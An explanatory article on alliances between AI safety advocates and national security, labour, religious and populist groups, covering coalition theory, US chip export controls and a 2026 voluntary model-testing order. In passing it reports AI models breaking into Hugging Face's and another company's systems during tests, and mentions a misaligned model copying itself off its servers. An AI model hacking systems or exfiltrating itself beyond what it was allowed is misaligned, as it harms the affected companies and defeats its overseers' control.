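# Political alliances between AI safety advocates and defence, economic and other interest groups

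## The groups involved and how coalitions between unlike groups work

AI safety advocates are people and organisations who press governments to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They worry that AI systems could help someone build a biological weapon or disable a power grid, and that developers could lose control of their systems. Few advocates hold public office, and they cannot pass laws alone, so they look for allies with their own reasons to want limits on AI. Potential allies include defence officials, trade unions, economists, parents' organisations, churches, and populist politicians of the left and the right.

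Coalitions of groups that disagree about most things are common in politics. In coalitions on AI safety, the members often disagree about whether the main danger exists. A union organiser may think that human extinction from AI is science fiction. A general may accept that an AI system could escape control and still want the most powerful one available before a rival has it. Much of the dispute over which partners to seek is about how much of this disagreement an alliance can withstand.

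### What the advocates ask for

Most of the advocates' demands concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that build them. Advocates want pre-release testing for dangerous abilities and security standards to protect a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief who copies the weights has the model. They also want companies to report incidents and pay for the harm their systems cause.

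*AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground* (Arnold and Toner, 2024) explains how some of this could work. Developers nearly always assess the risks of their own models, using improvised methods that outsiders cannot reproduce. Arnold and Toner would bring in independent auditors under a public supervisor, like the board that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. For incidents, they point to aviation, where a public body collects reports and has the power to investigate. On liability, they argue that nobody has a strong incentive to make a technology safe if nobody is accountable when it fails.

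Some advocates go further and want limits on development itself. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024).

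Parts of this programme have reached Congress. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes negotiations in September 2026 over a "duty of care". It would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their products. Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable.

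### Why they need partners

Public opinion seems to favour regulation. Demand Progress, in *250+ Orgs to Congress*, cites several polls in which an overwhelming majority of voters want government oversight of AI companies. But voters' support for regulation in a poll doesn't mean they will vote on it, and legislators pay more attention to voters who would desert them over an issue. Some progressive groups are trying to create such voters. In October 2026 one of them, Guardrails Action, threatened "active, mobilized opposition" to candidates who would not commit to safety regulation (Gold 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). A threat like that needs supporters in many districts, which unions and churches have but research institutes do not.

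The opposition has an easier task because a technology company can gain or lose a great deal from one clause in a bill and can pay people to work on that clause full time, while the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe is spread thinly over everyone. Arnold and Toner judged in 2024 that industry lobbyists had overtaken the supporters of regulation after an initial surprise, and that dozens of AI bills had largely stalled. Industry also has allies unlike itself. The signatories of Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) include the Consumer Technology Association, the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute and Concerned Veterans for America. Preemption means that a federal law removes the states' power to make or enforce their own laws on a matter.

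An AI bill also normally needs support from both parties to pass the US Senate. A minority of senators can keep most bills from a final vote by refusing to end debate. Ending debate usually takes 60 of the 100 votes, and neither party has held 60 seats since 2010. A presidential veto raises the requirement to two thirds of each chamber, and in September 2026 President Trump suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI. He also called the fears about the technology a "hoax", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. One way round these obstacles is to attach a measure to a bill that Congress feels bound to pass, such as the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence policy bill. To do this, advocates need supporters on the committees that write the bill.

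Advocates once got results without such allies. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield 2020) attributes the successes of AI researchers' campaigns between 2013 and 2019 to a shared culture and the scarcity of their skills. In April 2018 some 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, the company's contract with the Defense Department, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Scarce skills give employees this leverage over an employer, but not over a legislature. Researchers helped put autonomous weapons on the agenda of international negotiations but did not obtain a ban. Belfield expected their opportunity for influence to shrink as the terms of debate became fixed and AI became more political.

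### The possible partners

The national security community consists of defence and intelligence officials, the legislators who oversee them, and the think tanks and contractors that work with them. China hawks, some of whom belong to this community, want a hard policy towards China, including chip export controls, which forbid selling advanced AI chips to certain countries or require a licence to do so.

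The economic policy community includes finance and labour ministries, central banks, competition authorities, economists, unions, and the think tanks that shape economic rules. Unlike the rest, unions have a mass membership, and they usually take up AI as a workplace issue. For example, Consumer Federation of America (2026) published a letter to Congress whose signatories wanted federal reform to centre on AI's effects on workers and praised bills on workplace surveillance and labour-market data.

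Child-safety groups campaign against products that harm minors, recently including chatbots. Churches and other religious bodies tend to speak of human dignity and the worth of work. Civil rights and AI ethics groups focus on discrimination, surveillance and the power of companies over the people their systems judge. Populists claim to speak for ordinary people against an elite, in this case the owners of large technology companies. The best-known populist on the American right in this field is Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, who opened an investigation in September 2026 after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. State governments are also possible partners. That same month, 23 states urged Congress to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026).

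A partner's value depends on which resources the advocates lack. *Theories of the Policy Process* (Sabatier, 2007) lists six resources a coalition can have: members with legal authority to decide, favourable public opinion, information, people it can mobilise, money, and skilful leaders. AI safety advocates have information and some money from philanthropists, but few members with legal authority and few people to mobilise. The table describes each group's general tendency, and every group contains dissenters.

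| Group | What it fears | What it wants | What it brings | Where it conflicts with the safety agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National security community | Theft of models, AI-aided attacks, a rival's lead | Secure laboratories, early government access to models, military AI | Legal authority, classified knowledge, access to both parties | Wants stronger military systems soon; prefers secrecy to public reporting |
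| China hawks | Chinese superiority in AI | Chip export controls, faster American development | Votes and committee seats in both parties | Regard a slowdown as a gift to China; distrust treaties with it |
| Trade unions | Job losses, surveillance at work | A say in how employers use AI, help for displaced workers | Members, money, election volunteers | Often rank catastrophic risk low; some members build data centres |
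| Economists and economic officials | Mass unemployment, monopoly, financial shocks | Better data, competition policy, changes to tax and welfare | Expertise, access to finance ministries | Many count slower growth as a serious cost; more competition can mean more developers in a race |
| Civil rights and AI ethics groups | Discrimination, loss of privacy | Bias tests, privacy law, remedies for victims | Legal skill, long-standing networks | Some think extinction a distraction from present harm |
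| Child-safety groups | Chatbots that exploit or endanger minors | Age limits, safer design, a right to sue | Public sympathy, parents as witnesses, support in both parties | Rules for consumer products may not touch unreleased frontier models |
| Churches | Loss of human dignity and of meaningful work | Human judgement in grave decisions | Congregations, moral authority | Often prefer broad principles to technical rules |
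| Left populists | Corporate power, inequality | Taxes, limits on data centres, the break-up of large companies | Activists, pressure on Democratic candidates | Hostile to any bargain with the companies |
| Right populists | Power of technology companies over families, jobs and speech | Liability, freedom for states to act | Republican votes and voters | Distrust new federal agencies and international bodies |
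| State officials | Harm to residents, loss of their own powers | Federal rules that leave state law standing | Power to make and enforce law | Oppose preemption, which may be the price of a federal bill |

The groups with the most members mostly worry about things other than catastrophe, and the officials who take catastrophe most seriously tend to want more powerful AI for their own side. Even agreement on a measure may not be enough for an alliance. Demand Progress' *AI Preemption* (2026), a joint statement from June 2026, called new federal powers over AI audits important but opposed the draft legislation that contained them, because it would also have overridden state laws.

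### How unlike groups come to agree

Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith published the advocacy coalition framework in 1988 to explain why some policy conflicts last for decades, and scholars have applied and revised it since (Jenkins-Smith and Weible, 2025, *The Advocacy Coalition Framework*). The framework sorts the beliefs of people who specialise in a policy field into three layers. Deep core beliefs concern human nature, liberty and equality, and the proper reach of the state. People acquire them largely in childhood and seldom change them. Policy core beliefs apply to a whole field, such as water policy in California. They include views on how serious the problem is, what causes it, whose welfare counts, and whether governments or markets should deal with it. These are also very hard to change. Secondary beliefs cover details such as a budget, the wording of a rule, or conditions in one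 place.

Groups can compromise on secondary matters far more easily than on deep core or policy core beliefs. Sabatier's example is Lake Tahoe, where some people want to develop land and others want to preserve it. Neither side will give up its view, but both might agree to restrict building on steep slopes where erosion is severe. The equivalents in AI policy would be the size of model a law covers, which agency does the testing, or how many days a company has to report an incident. Whether AI threatens human survival is a policy core question, and changing a bill's wording won't settle it.

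Sabatier defines an advocacy coalition as people who share policy core beliefs and coordinate to a real degree. A union and a defence think tank that both support audits don't meet that definition, because they agree only on a secondary matter. The theory gives little reason to expect their alliance to outlast it. The case studies are mixed. In California, recreational and commercial fishers united against protected marine areas, but they disagreed about what had caused the problem and remained divided. Research there found that shared beliefs predicted who worked together better than perceptions of power did. But another study that Sabatier cites found political actors giving up some policy core beliefs for party unity and votes. AI policy is also young, and Ingold, Fischer and Varone (2025) point out that how actors organise in new fields remains largely unclear, probably because their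 beliefs about the policy have not yet settled. Legislators and unions may therefore be easier to persuade on AI than on an older issue such as water policy, and AI safety advocates may themselves be persuaded by their partners.

*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) describes a coalition whose members need not share beliefs. Baptists support laws that close bars on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support them because bars are their competitors. The Baptists give politicians a reason they can state in public, the bootleggers gain customers, and the regulators are content because the rule is easy to administer. Yandle, an economist, had reviewed proposed regulations for the US government and met industry representatives who feared he would succeed in abolishing costly rules. He concluded that industry and labour often want regulation to protect them from competition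 and technological change.

Suppose Congress considered an expensive licence for training frontier models. Safety advocates might support it because it would slow dangerous work, and a large AI company because smaller rivals could not afford it. A union whose members fear replacement would fit the theory equally well. The company, as the bootlegger, would have an interest in how the law was drafted, since it would profit from a costly rule that shut out rivals whether or not the rule reduced any risk. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle noted that others had used the theory to explain subjects as different as antitrust law and the North American Free Trade Agreement. A theory that fits so many laws after the event is less useful for predicting which pairs will win. Yandle himself observed that a century of agitation had not closed the saloons, even on most Sundays.

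An incompletely theorized agreement is an agreement on a measure among people who support it for different reasons and leave those reasons unsettled. The term comes from the legal scholar Sunstein's *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), which observes that people in legal disputes often agree on a result while disagreeing on principle. When an abstraction divides them, they move to something more particular. Sunstein's lectures, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, extended the idea from courts to democratic discussion. People can also agree on an abstraction and leave its application open. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) gives freedom of speech as an example. Constitutions depend on agreements of that sort, but a coalition that wants a particular law needs to agree on the particulars.

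Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, brought the idea to AI policy. They addressed scholars who worried about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and scholars who worried about far more capable future systems. Such an agreement suits a dispute, they argued, when the disagreement looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. They proposed four subjects:

- norms for publishing AI research that others could misuse
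- international regulation of military AI
- protection of public debate from AI-made disinformation
- protection of citizens from hidden manipulation

A scholar who fears criminals and one who fears the open release of a future system that nobody can control could both support the same precautions.

Their historical evidence is suggestive at best. They contrast a 2003 public quarrel between two leading scientists over nanotechnology, which turned into a caricature of the field, with two successes: the biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 to set standards for recombinant DNA research, and the experts whose work helped lead to the 1972 anti-ballistic missile treaty. Three brief cases are not enough to separate the effect of unity from the other differences between them. All three also concern experts, who have less to lose from a policy than a union or an arms contractor.

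Stix and Maas identify three weaknesses in such agreements. Because the parties never examine their differences, they may not know which future question will break the agreement. If they rush to agree on one policy, they may cut short a conversation that would have led them both to a better one. A careless agreement may also settle on a phrase, such as "responsible AI development", that commits nobody to anything. To avoid this last problem, Stix and Maas suggest staying close to concrete measures, such as a certification scheme with named tests.

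*Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (Critch, 2023) introduced the term "conflationary alliance" for an alliance held together by a word that its members understand differently. Between 2008 and 2018 Critch, an AI researcher, asked dozens of people what they meant by "consciousness". He recalls about thirty of the conversations and counts seventeen meanings, from introspection to the sense of balance. Nearly all of these people thought consciousness valuable, and more than four fifths seemed surprised to hear what others meant by it. Critch did not run a formal study and reported from memory. An alliance around such a word grows because of the confusion, and its members have a reason to resist definitions, which would split them. A reader who selected the post for the forum's front page found the concept useful but the evidence for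 an actual alliance around consciousness thin.

Critch suggests, without arguing the case, that "safety" may be another such word. For a parent, safe AI could mean a chatbot that will not encourage a child to self-harm. For a defence official, it could mean a model that a spy cannot steal, and for an AI safety advocate, a system that people can still correct or switch off. All three might campaign for an AI safety agency and then disagree about how it should spend its first budget. Parties to an incompletely theorized agreement, by contrast, know that their reasons differ but have agreed on what the agency will do.

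### From a joint letter to a merger

Groups can also choose how closely to bind themselves. A joint letter commits its signatories only to its text at the time they sign, and leaves them free to disagree about everything else. In September 2026, for example, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump to publish the voluntary framework under which the government reviews frontier systems.

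Members of a single-issue coalition pursue one outcome and disband once they have won or lost. Demand Progress convened more than 250 organisations, including unions, artists, parents' groups and environmentalists, to keep a ban on state AI laws out of a defence spending bill. Opposing a clause is the easiest task for such a coalition because its members do not have to agree on a replacement.

A standing alliance lasts from one issue to the next and takes common positions. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026), which has more than 240 member organisations, asked a commission of House Democrats in July for mandatory bias testing, privacy protection and no preemption language. A member that would accept preemption in return for strict rules on frontier models would have to argue against its own alliance. Permanence gives a small group a hearing it could not get alone, but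 also exposes it to agenda drift, in which the aims of stronger partners gradually replace the alliance's first aim.

In a merger of agendas, the groups adopt each other's aims as their own. An AI safety organisation would then campaign for wage insurance, for example, even where this did nothing to reduce catastrophic risk. Stix and Maas explicitly do not ask for this, and they think a variety of views is healthy for a field. Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists fit none of these forms, since they can help each other for years without meeting.

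### The quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety

People worried about AI cooperated badly at first. In March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a pause, some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers who also wanted to restrain the AI industry. They objected that the letter gave speculative risks too much attention and neglected harm that companies were already doing.

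Bristow and colleagues describe each side's grievances, though they insist that the picture of two camps is a caricature. Critics on the ethics side accused safety researchers of believing the industry's hype, of coming from a narrow and privileged background, and of drawing money and attention away from people AI was already hurting. Some suspected that companies liked talk of extinction because it distracted regulators from their existing products, in effect accusing the Baptists of working for the bootleggers. Safety researchers replied that their critics dismissed the danger with insults instead of arguments. If uncontrollable AI was coming, they said, attending only to present harms was like rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic.

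Safety researchers generally thought that people would eventually be able to build autonomous systems beyond human control, while ethics researchers thought the chance of this was negligible for the foreseeable future. In Sabatier's terms, this underlying disagreement is over a policy core belief. The bitterness between the two sides fits the "devil shift" he also describes, in which people in a long conflict come to see their opponents as more wicked and more powerful than they are. Yet Bristow and colleagues also found that both sides distrusted the companies' promises and supported many of the same policy proposals.

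Arnold and Toner argued in 2024 that the two camps were helping lobbyists by fighting each other, and could instead work together on public expertise, better measurement, independent audits, incident tracking, disclosure and liability. Their list is persuasive because each item serves both camps' own goals. Their claim that the fighting helped lobbyists is harder to assess, because AI bills were also failing in Congress for other reasons, including Republican opposition to regulation, and Arnold and Toner do not try to separate the causes.

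Some cooperation came later. By September 2026 the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and consumer and democracy groups such as Public Citizen and Common Cause had signed the same letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The letter followed a summer in which AI agents broke into a real company's systems, so the cooperation may owe as much to events as to skill in building coalitions.

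## The case for allying with defence and national security

AI safety advocates who favour an alliance with the national security community argue that its officials already do much of what advocates want from a government. These officials plan for disasters that have never happened and can block a sale or delay a product within days. Advocates need not persuade them that AI might escape human control, because the officials already fear stolen models, AI-aided hacking and new weapons.

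### What security officials can offer

Defence planners have to prepare for threats before there is evidence of harm, whereas regulators usually want evidence that a product has hurt people before they restrict it. Governments run missile warning systems and stockpile smallpox vaccine against events that are unlikely in any given year, because a single failure would be intolerable. Nuclear planners routinely work with odds like a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe, which a commerce official may find alarmist. This approach only partly suits AI, because planners mostly think about enemies with intentions, such as foreign powers, and not about a system that has slipped out of its developer's control.

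Security agencies can also act under existing law. The Commerce Department can restrict an export by publishing a rule and taking comments afterwards. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, policy consultant De Mooy (2026) writes that the government used an export control order in the summer of 2026 to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days. Congress has never acted so quickly on AI. De Mooy objects that officials had published no criteria or timetable for such interventions, and that such discretion depends on relationships and often on politics. Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon at the time.

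Members of both parties support measures against China, which helps such bills reach the 60 votes that most legislation needs in the Senate. In 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved one chip bill by 42 votes to 2 and another by 42 to 0, although much of the industry lobbied against such legislation.

Finally, Congress can attach security measures to the NDAA, which it has passed every year for half a century. The NDAA that President Trump signed on 18 December 2025 included limits on American investment in Chinese AI and other sensitive technology, according to Mayer Brown's *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule* (2026). But the NDAA can stall like any other bill. On 14 July 2026 Senate Democrats refused to open debate on the next one, citing military action involving Iran and the level of spending, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends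 NDAA to Senate*. Party leaders also settle the final text in private, where they can remove a popular measure without a vote.

### Chips, weights and tests

Chip export controls work because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can supply them. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and the Dutch company ASML makes machines that the most advanced chip factories need. A government with power over these companies can limit who obtains large amounts of computing power. Security officials use that power to slow the Chinese military, while safety advocates hope it will reduce the number of developers able to build the most dangerous systems. Safety advocates also want governments to know where the chips are, because nobody could enforce a future limit on training otherwise.

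Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, written by an analyst who works on export controls, makes the safety argument for them. It replies to Zilan Qian, who had argued that Americans damage cooperation with Chinese researchers when they call the controls "AI safety". The analyst draws an analogy with nuclear weapons, which governments can stop from spreading while still working with other countries on reactor safety and waste, and would keep the restrictions even if cooperation suffered. The analyst also concedes to Qian that controls create winners and losers, that Americans tend to assume they should be among the winners, and that China hawks and protectionists support the policy for reasons unrelated to existential risk.

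Chip controls also don't restrain American developers. A hawk may want a lead over China so that American companies can build faster, while a safety advocate may want one so that those companies can slow down without being overtaken. Critics of the alliance argue that it feeds an arms race.

Protecting model weights serves the two groups more evenly. A foreign intelligence service that stole the weights could retrain the model to remove its refusals to help with weapons, and the developer could not recall it. Some defences against theft, such as limits on how much data can leave a server, would also make it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself elsewhere. These defences are expensive and slow the developer's own researchers, so a government requirement would help companies that fear losing ground to less careful rivals.

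In January 2025, the Biden administration used export law for part of this job by placing controls on the weights of certain closed models (models whose developers do not publish the weights). FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* lists the official reasons, which included chemical and biological weapons, offensive cyber operations and mass surveillance. A licence requirement does not stop theft, but it can set security conditions for companies that hold the weights abroad. Safety advocates also valued the control on weights, but a general interest in security was not enough to preserve it. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally removed the control in November 2026, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

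Companies need the government's knowledge to test models for dangerous abilities. A cyber test should resemble the systems that foreign hackers attack, and intelligence agencies know the most about those attacks. In biology, testers must judge whether a model's advice would help someone past the steps where weapons programmes have failed. Tests of nuclear knowledge are even harder for a company to design alone, because the law keeps secret the facts that a model must not reveal. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests models by agreement with developers, does not fully solve this problem. Its experts do not necessarily have access to classified information, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026).

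Safety advocates want these tests so that someone can delay or refuse a dangerous release. A columnist in Semafor's *View* argues that the real purpose of federal testing is to give the government advance knowledge of new AI capabilities, including ones it could use in its own cyber attacks. A security agency with that purpose gains from early access even if it never blocks a model.

### From a university think tank to the chip rules

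A single foundation funded much of the link between the two groups. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was the largest funder of research on AI risk, and its money came mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. In January 2019 it gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington. CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence community's research agency and had earlier worked on catastrophic risks at Oxford.

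CSET's analysts wrote about subjects that security officials already cared about, such as Chinese investment, skilled immigration and chip supply. Several studies identified chipmaking equipment as a source of power over China for the United States and its allies. In 2021 Matheny and Tarun Chhabra, a CSET fellow, took senior posts on technology and security in the Biden White House. Saif Khan, who had written much of the work on chips, also joined the administration.

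Open Philanthropy funded a second route into government through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit founded in 2022. Horizon pays people with technical knowledge to spend a year or two in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. In October 2023 *Politico* reported that fellows were working on AI policy in the offices of influential senators and in several departments while Open Philanthropy, which had ties to leading AI companies, covered their pay. Critics told *Politico* that the fellows drew attention from present harms to speculative ones, and that the licences some of their allies favoured would protect the biggest developers from competition. Scientific societies have long paid for fellows in Congress, so the arrangement was not new, but readers could reasonably ask who had chosen the experts and why so many of them shared a funder.

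On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Its stated aim was to counter China's military modernisation, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. A year later the department extended the rules to less capable chips and more types of equipment, and tried to close routes through third countries.

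This episode is the best evidence that people connected with AI safety have changed security policy. Analysts from a centre that a safety funder had created studied the supply chain, and some of them then held office while the government wrote the rules. But the first Trump administration had already cut off Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and pressed the Netherlands to withhold ASML's best machines, so some new restriction on Chinese technology was likely anyway. The analysts probably influenced mainly the design of the rules, especially the focus on chips for training AI and the machines that make them. Whether AI safety advocates deserve credit even for that depends on whether they include people such as Chhabra, who argued for the controls as a way to compete with China.

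### Chip controls in 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration showed that a president can easily loosen controls that rest on executive power. Late in 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, tried to attach the GAIN AI Act to the National Defense Authorization Act. It would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before selling to China. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Nvidia led lobbying against the measure with White House support. Negotiators left it out of the final text.

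On 4 December 2025, Republican Senator Pete Ricketts and Democratic Senator Chris Coons introduced the SAFE CHIPS Act with colleagues from both parties. It would have required the Commerce Department to refuse, for 30 months, export licences for chips better than those China could already buy. Four days later, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its much more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied Trump for months.

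The consequences were smaller than either side expected. By 11 May 2026 the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Nvidia later reported that H200 sales in China made up less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter, and it has since stopped those shipments.

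Congress responded with the AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 42 to 2 in January 2026. The bill as introduced would have required the department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licences, and would have let Congress block a sale by joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). But a president can veto a joint resolution, so the procedure would have been weakest against a president who wanted the sale. In March the same committee voted 42 to 0 for a version of the Chip Security Act, which would make exporters track where their chips go.

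By September, Senate Republicans had agreed to put the chip bills into a large amendment to the NDAA. The House had passed its version in July without similar provisions. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes a letter from industry groups, whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, urging congressional leaders to keep the tracking bill out. Anthropic was the notable exception among the large AI companies.

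Two events then strengthened the bills' supporters. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, and Nvidia fell into a scandal over Huang's affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. She had worked for Megaspeed, a Singapore company already accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Huang resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later, after Trump had lobbied the board. Sponsors from both parties cited the affair when they called for adding their bills to the NDAA, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The White House contributed text on overseas data centres to the AI OVERWATCH Act without endorsing it.

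On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the bills needed to be included in the final NDAA. As of 4 December the negotiators had not published the text and neither chamber had voted on it.

| Bill | What it would do | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Give American customers first call on advanced chips | Left out of the NDAA in December 2025 |
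| SAFE CHIPS Act | Make the Commerce Department refuse licences for better chips for 30 months | Not among the bills cleared for the NDAA |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Block sales of chips of Nvidia's Blackwell class to China and limit remote access to advanced chips | Cleared for the final NDAA |
| Chip Security Act | Require a tracking or inventory mechanism for exported AI chips | Cleared for the final NDAA |
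| MATCH Act | Press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, and apply US controls if they refuse | Cleared, with a ban on servicing existing machines softened to a permission requirement |

Even if Congress passes all three, the law may not reverse the December 2025 decision. Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months on Blackwell-class chips, which are a generation ahead of the H200. Trump has repeatedly said China should not have those chips. Congress would therefore be writing his existing position into law, which would still matter if he or a successor changed course. Lau and colleagues described a permanent ban a few days earlier, so the published text could be stricter.

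Chinese developers could legally rent restricted chips in foreign data centres, which smuggling rules do not cover. The Commerce Department closed this gap with a rule released on 16 November 2026 and effective three days later. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives large amounts of computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's speed and precision, or about 750 H100 or H200 chips according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres must also find out who ultimately owns their customers. Safety researchers have wanted such checks for years, so that governments would notice when someone rents enough chips to train a frontier model, but this rule does not cover American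 customers.

Safety advocates agreed with most of these measures, but there is little sign that their support was decisive for any of them. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the November rule. Their stated concern was foreign adversaries. The sponsors in Congress cited China, smuggling and Nvidia's conduct. Anthropic's support at least prevented the industry from presenting a united front, and analysts paid by safety funders have done much of the technical work on tracking chips. But the GAIN AI Act failed in 2025, and similar measures advanced in 2026 after a spy scandal and an election, neither of which safety advocates caused.

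### Pre-release testing, from Mythos to the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would limit the release of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it could find and exploit security flaws in software. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model, according to CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*. The Trump administration, which had promised a hands-off approach to AI, began drafting an order on testing. Without any new law, the White House also stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos.

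Officials disagreed about who should do the testing and how far it should go. The Commerce Department wanted to keep the work at CAISI, and the intelligence agencies wanted to do it themselves. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, suggested a system like the one for approving new medicines. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, publicly contradicted him.

During these negotiations, more than 60 of Trump's political allies wrote to him through Humans First, a conservative group. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) made the letter public on 18 May. The signatories included Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and around three dozen church leaders. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* also names AI safety advocates Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI among them. The signatories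 compared frontier AI to nuclear systems and aviation, and asked for mandatory testing and government approval before release.

The order that Trump planned to sign on 21 May was much weaker. It invited companies to submit their most advanced models to security agencies up to 90 days before release, and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated their support. Trump called off the signing while executives were travelling to the ceremony, saying he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned him. Sacks feared that voluntary review would turn into licensing in practice and that a later president could make it compulsory. He reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). If so, the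 draft's association with safety advocates gave its opponents an argument against it, even though security officials had negotiated the text.

In a poll of Republican voters released by the Future of Life Institute on 22 May, 79 percent supported government safety tests before models are released, and 87 percent supported a power to block models that threaten national security. An organisation that campaigns for such tests commissioned the poll, but the margins are large enough to suggest that Trump's voters would have tolerated a stronger order.

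Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, without a ceremony. The revision cut the maximum review from 90 days to 30, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the government first develops a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, then decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and may help choose those partners. The order gives no agency the power to delay a release and does not mention tests for biological misuse, nuclear misuse or loss of control.

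The Humans First letter probably did not cause this order. Officials had been negotiating the text for weeks before the letter arrived, and Trump rejected its central demand in both versions of the order. The letter and the poll may have made it harder for him to abandon testing, but press accounts explain why he dropped the order in May much better than why he revived it in June. Concern about cyber attacks on banks and infrastructure would explain most of what he signed. Safety advocates more plausibly had an earlier, indirect influence, since researchers worried about AI risk founded Anthropic, and the company's decision to withhold Mythos alerted officials to the threat.

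The administration then carried out the order with the secrecy typical of security agencies. On 26 June *CAISI Letter* (2026), published by Senator Budd's office, cited reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. The administration completed the testing framework at the start of August and kept it confidential. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". But neither companies nor officials have to reveal the results of a review, or even whether one took place, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* points out. Officials have good reason to hide a test that would show an enemy how to attack a power grid. But an attacker would gain much less from knowing how many models they have examined or which ability triggers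 a review, and outsiders need such facts to judge whether the tests are any good.

Some security-minded legislators have since moved closer to the advocates' main concern. Three days after Trump signed the order, Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026) described a letter from Banks, the sponsor of the AI OVERWATCH Act. Banks supported the order and urged the administration to require testers to consider AI that improves itself without human intervention. The framework is secret, so the public cannot tell whether testers consider this.

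## The case for allying with labour and economic policy groups

Security officials can act quickly, but they bring few voters and often work in secret. Unions and economic policy groups could give AI safety advocates a public following, because jobs and prices motivate more people than the risk of extinction does. In November 2025, for example, Georgia's voters removed two Republicans from the commission that regulates electricity prices, after a campaign about rising bills in which data centres were a major issue. Fear of losing control of AI is less likely to decide an election while nobody has experienced such a disaster.

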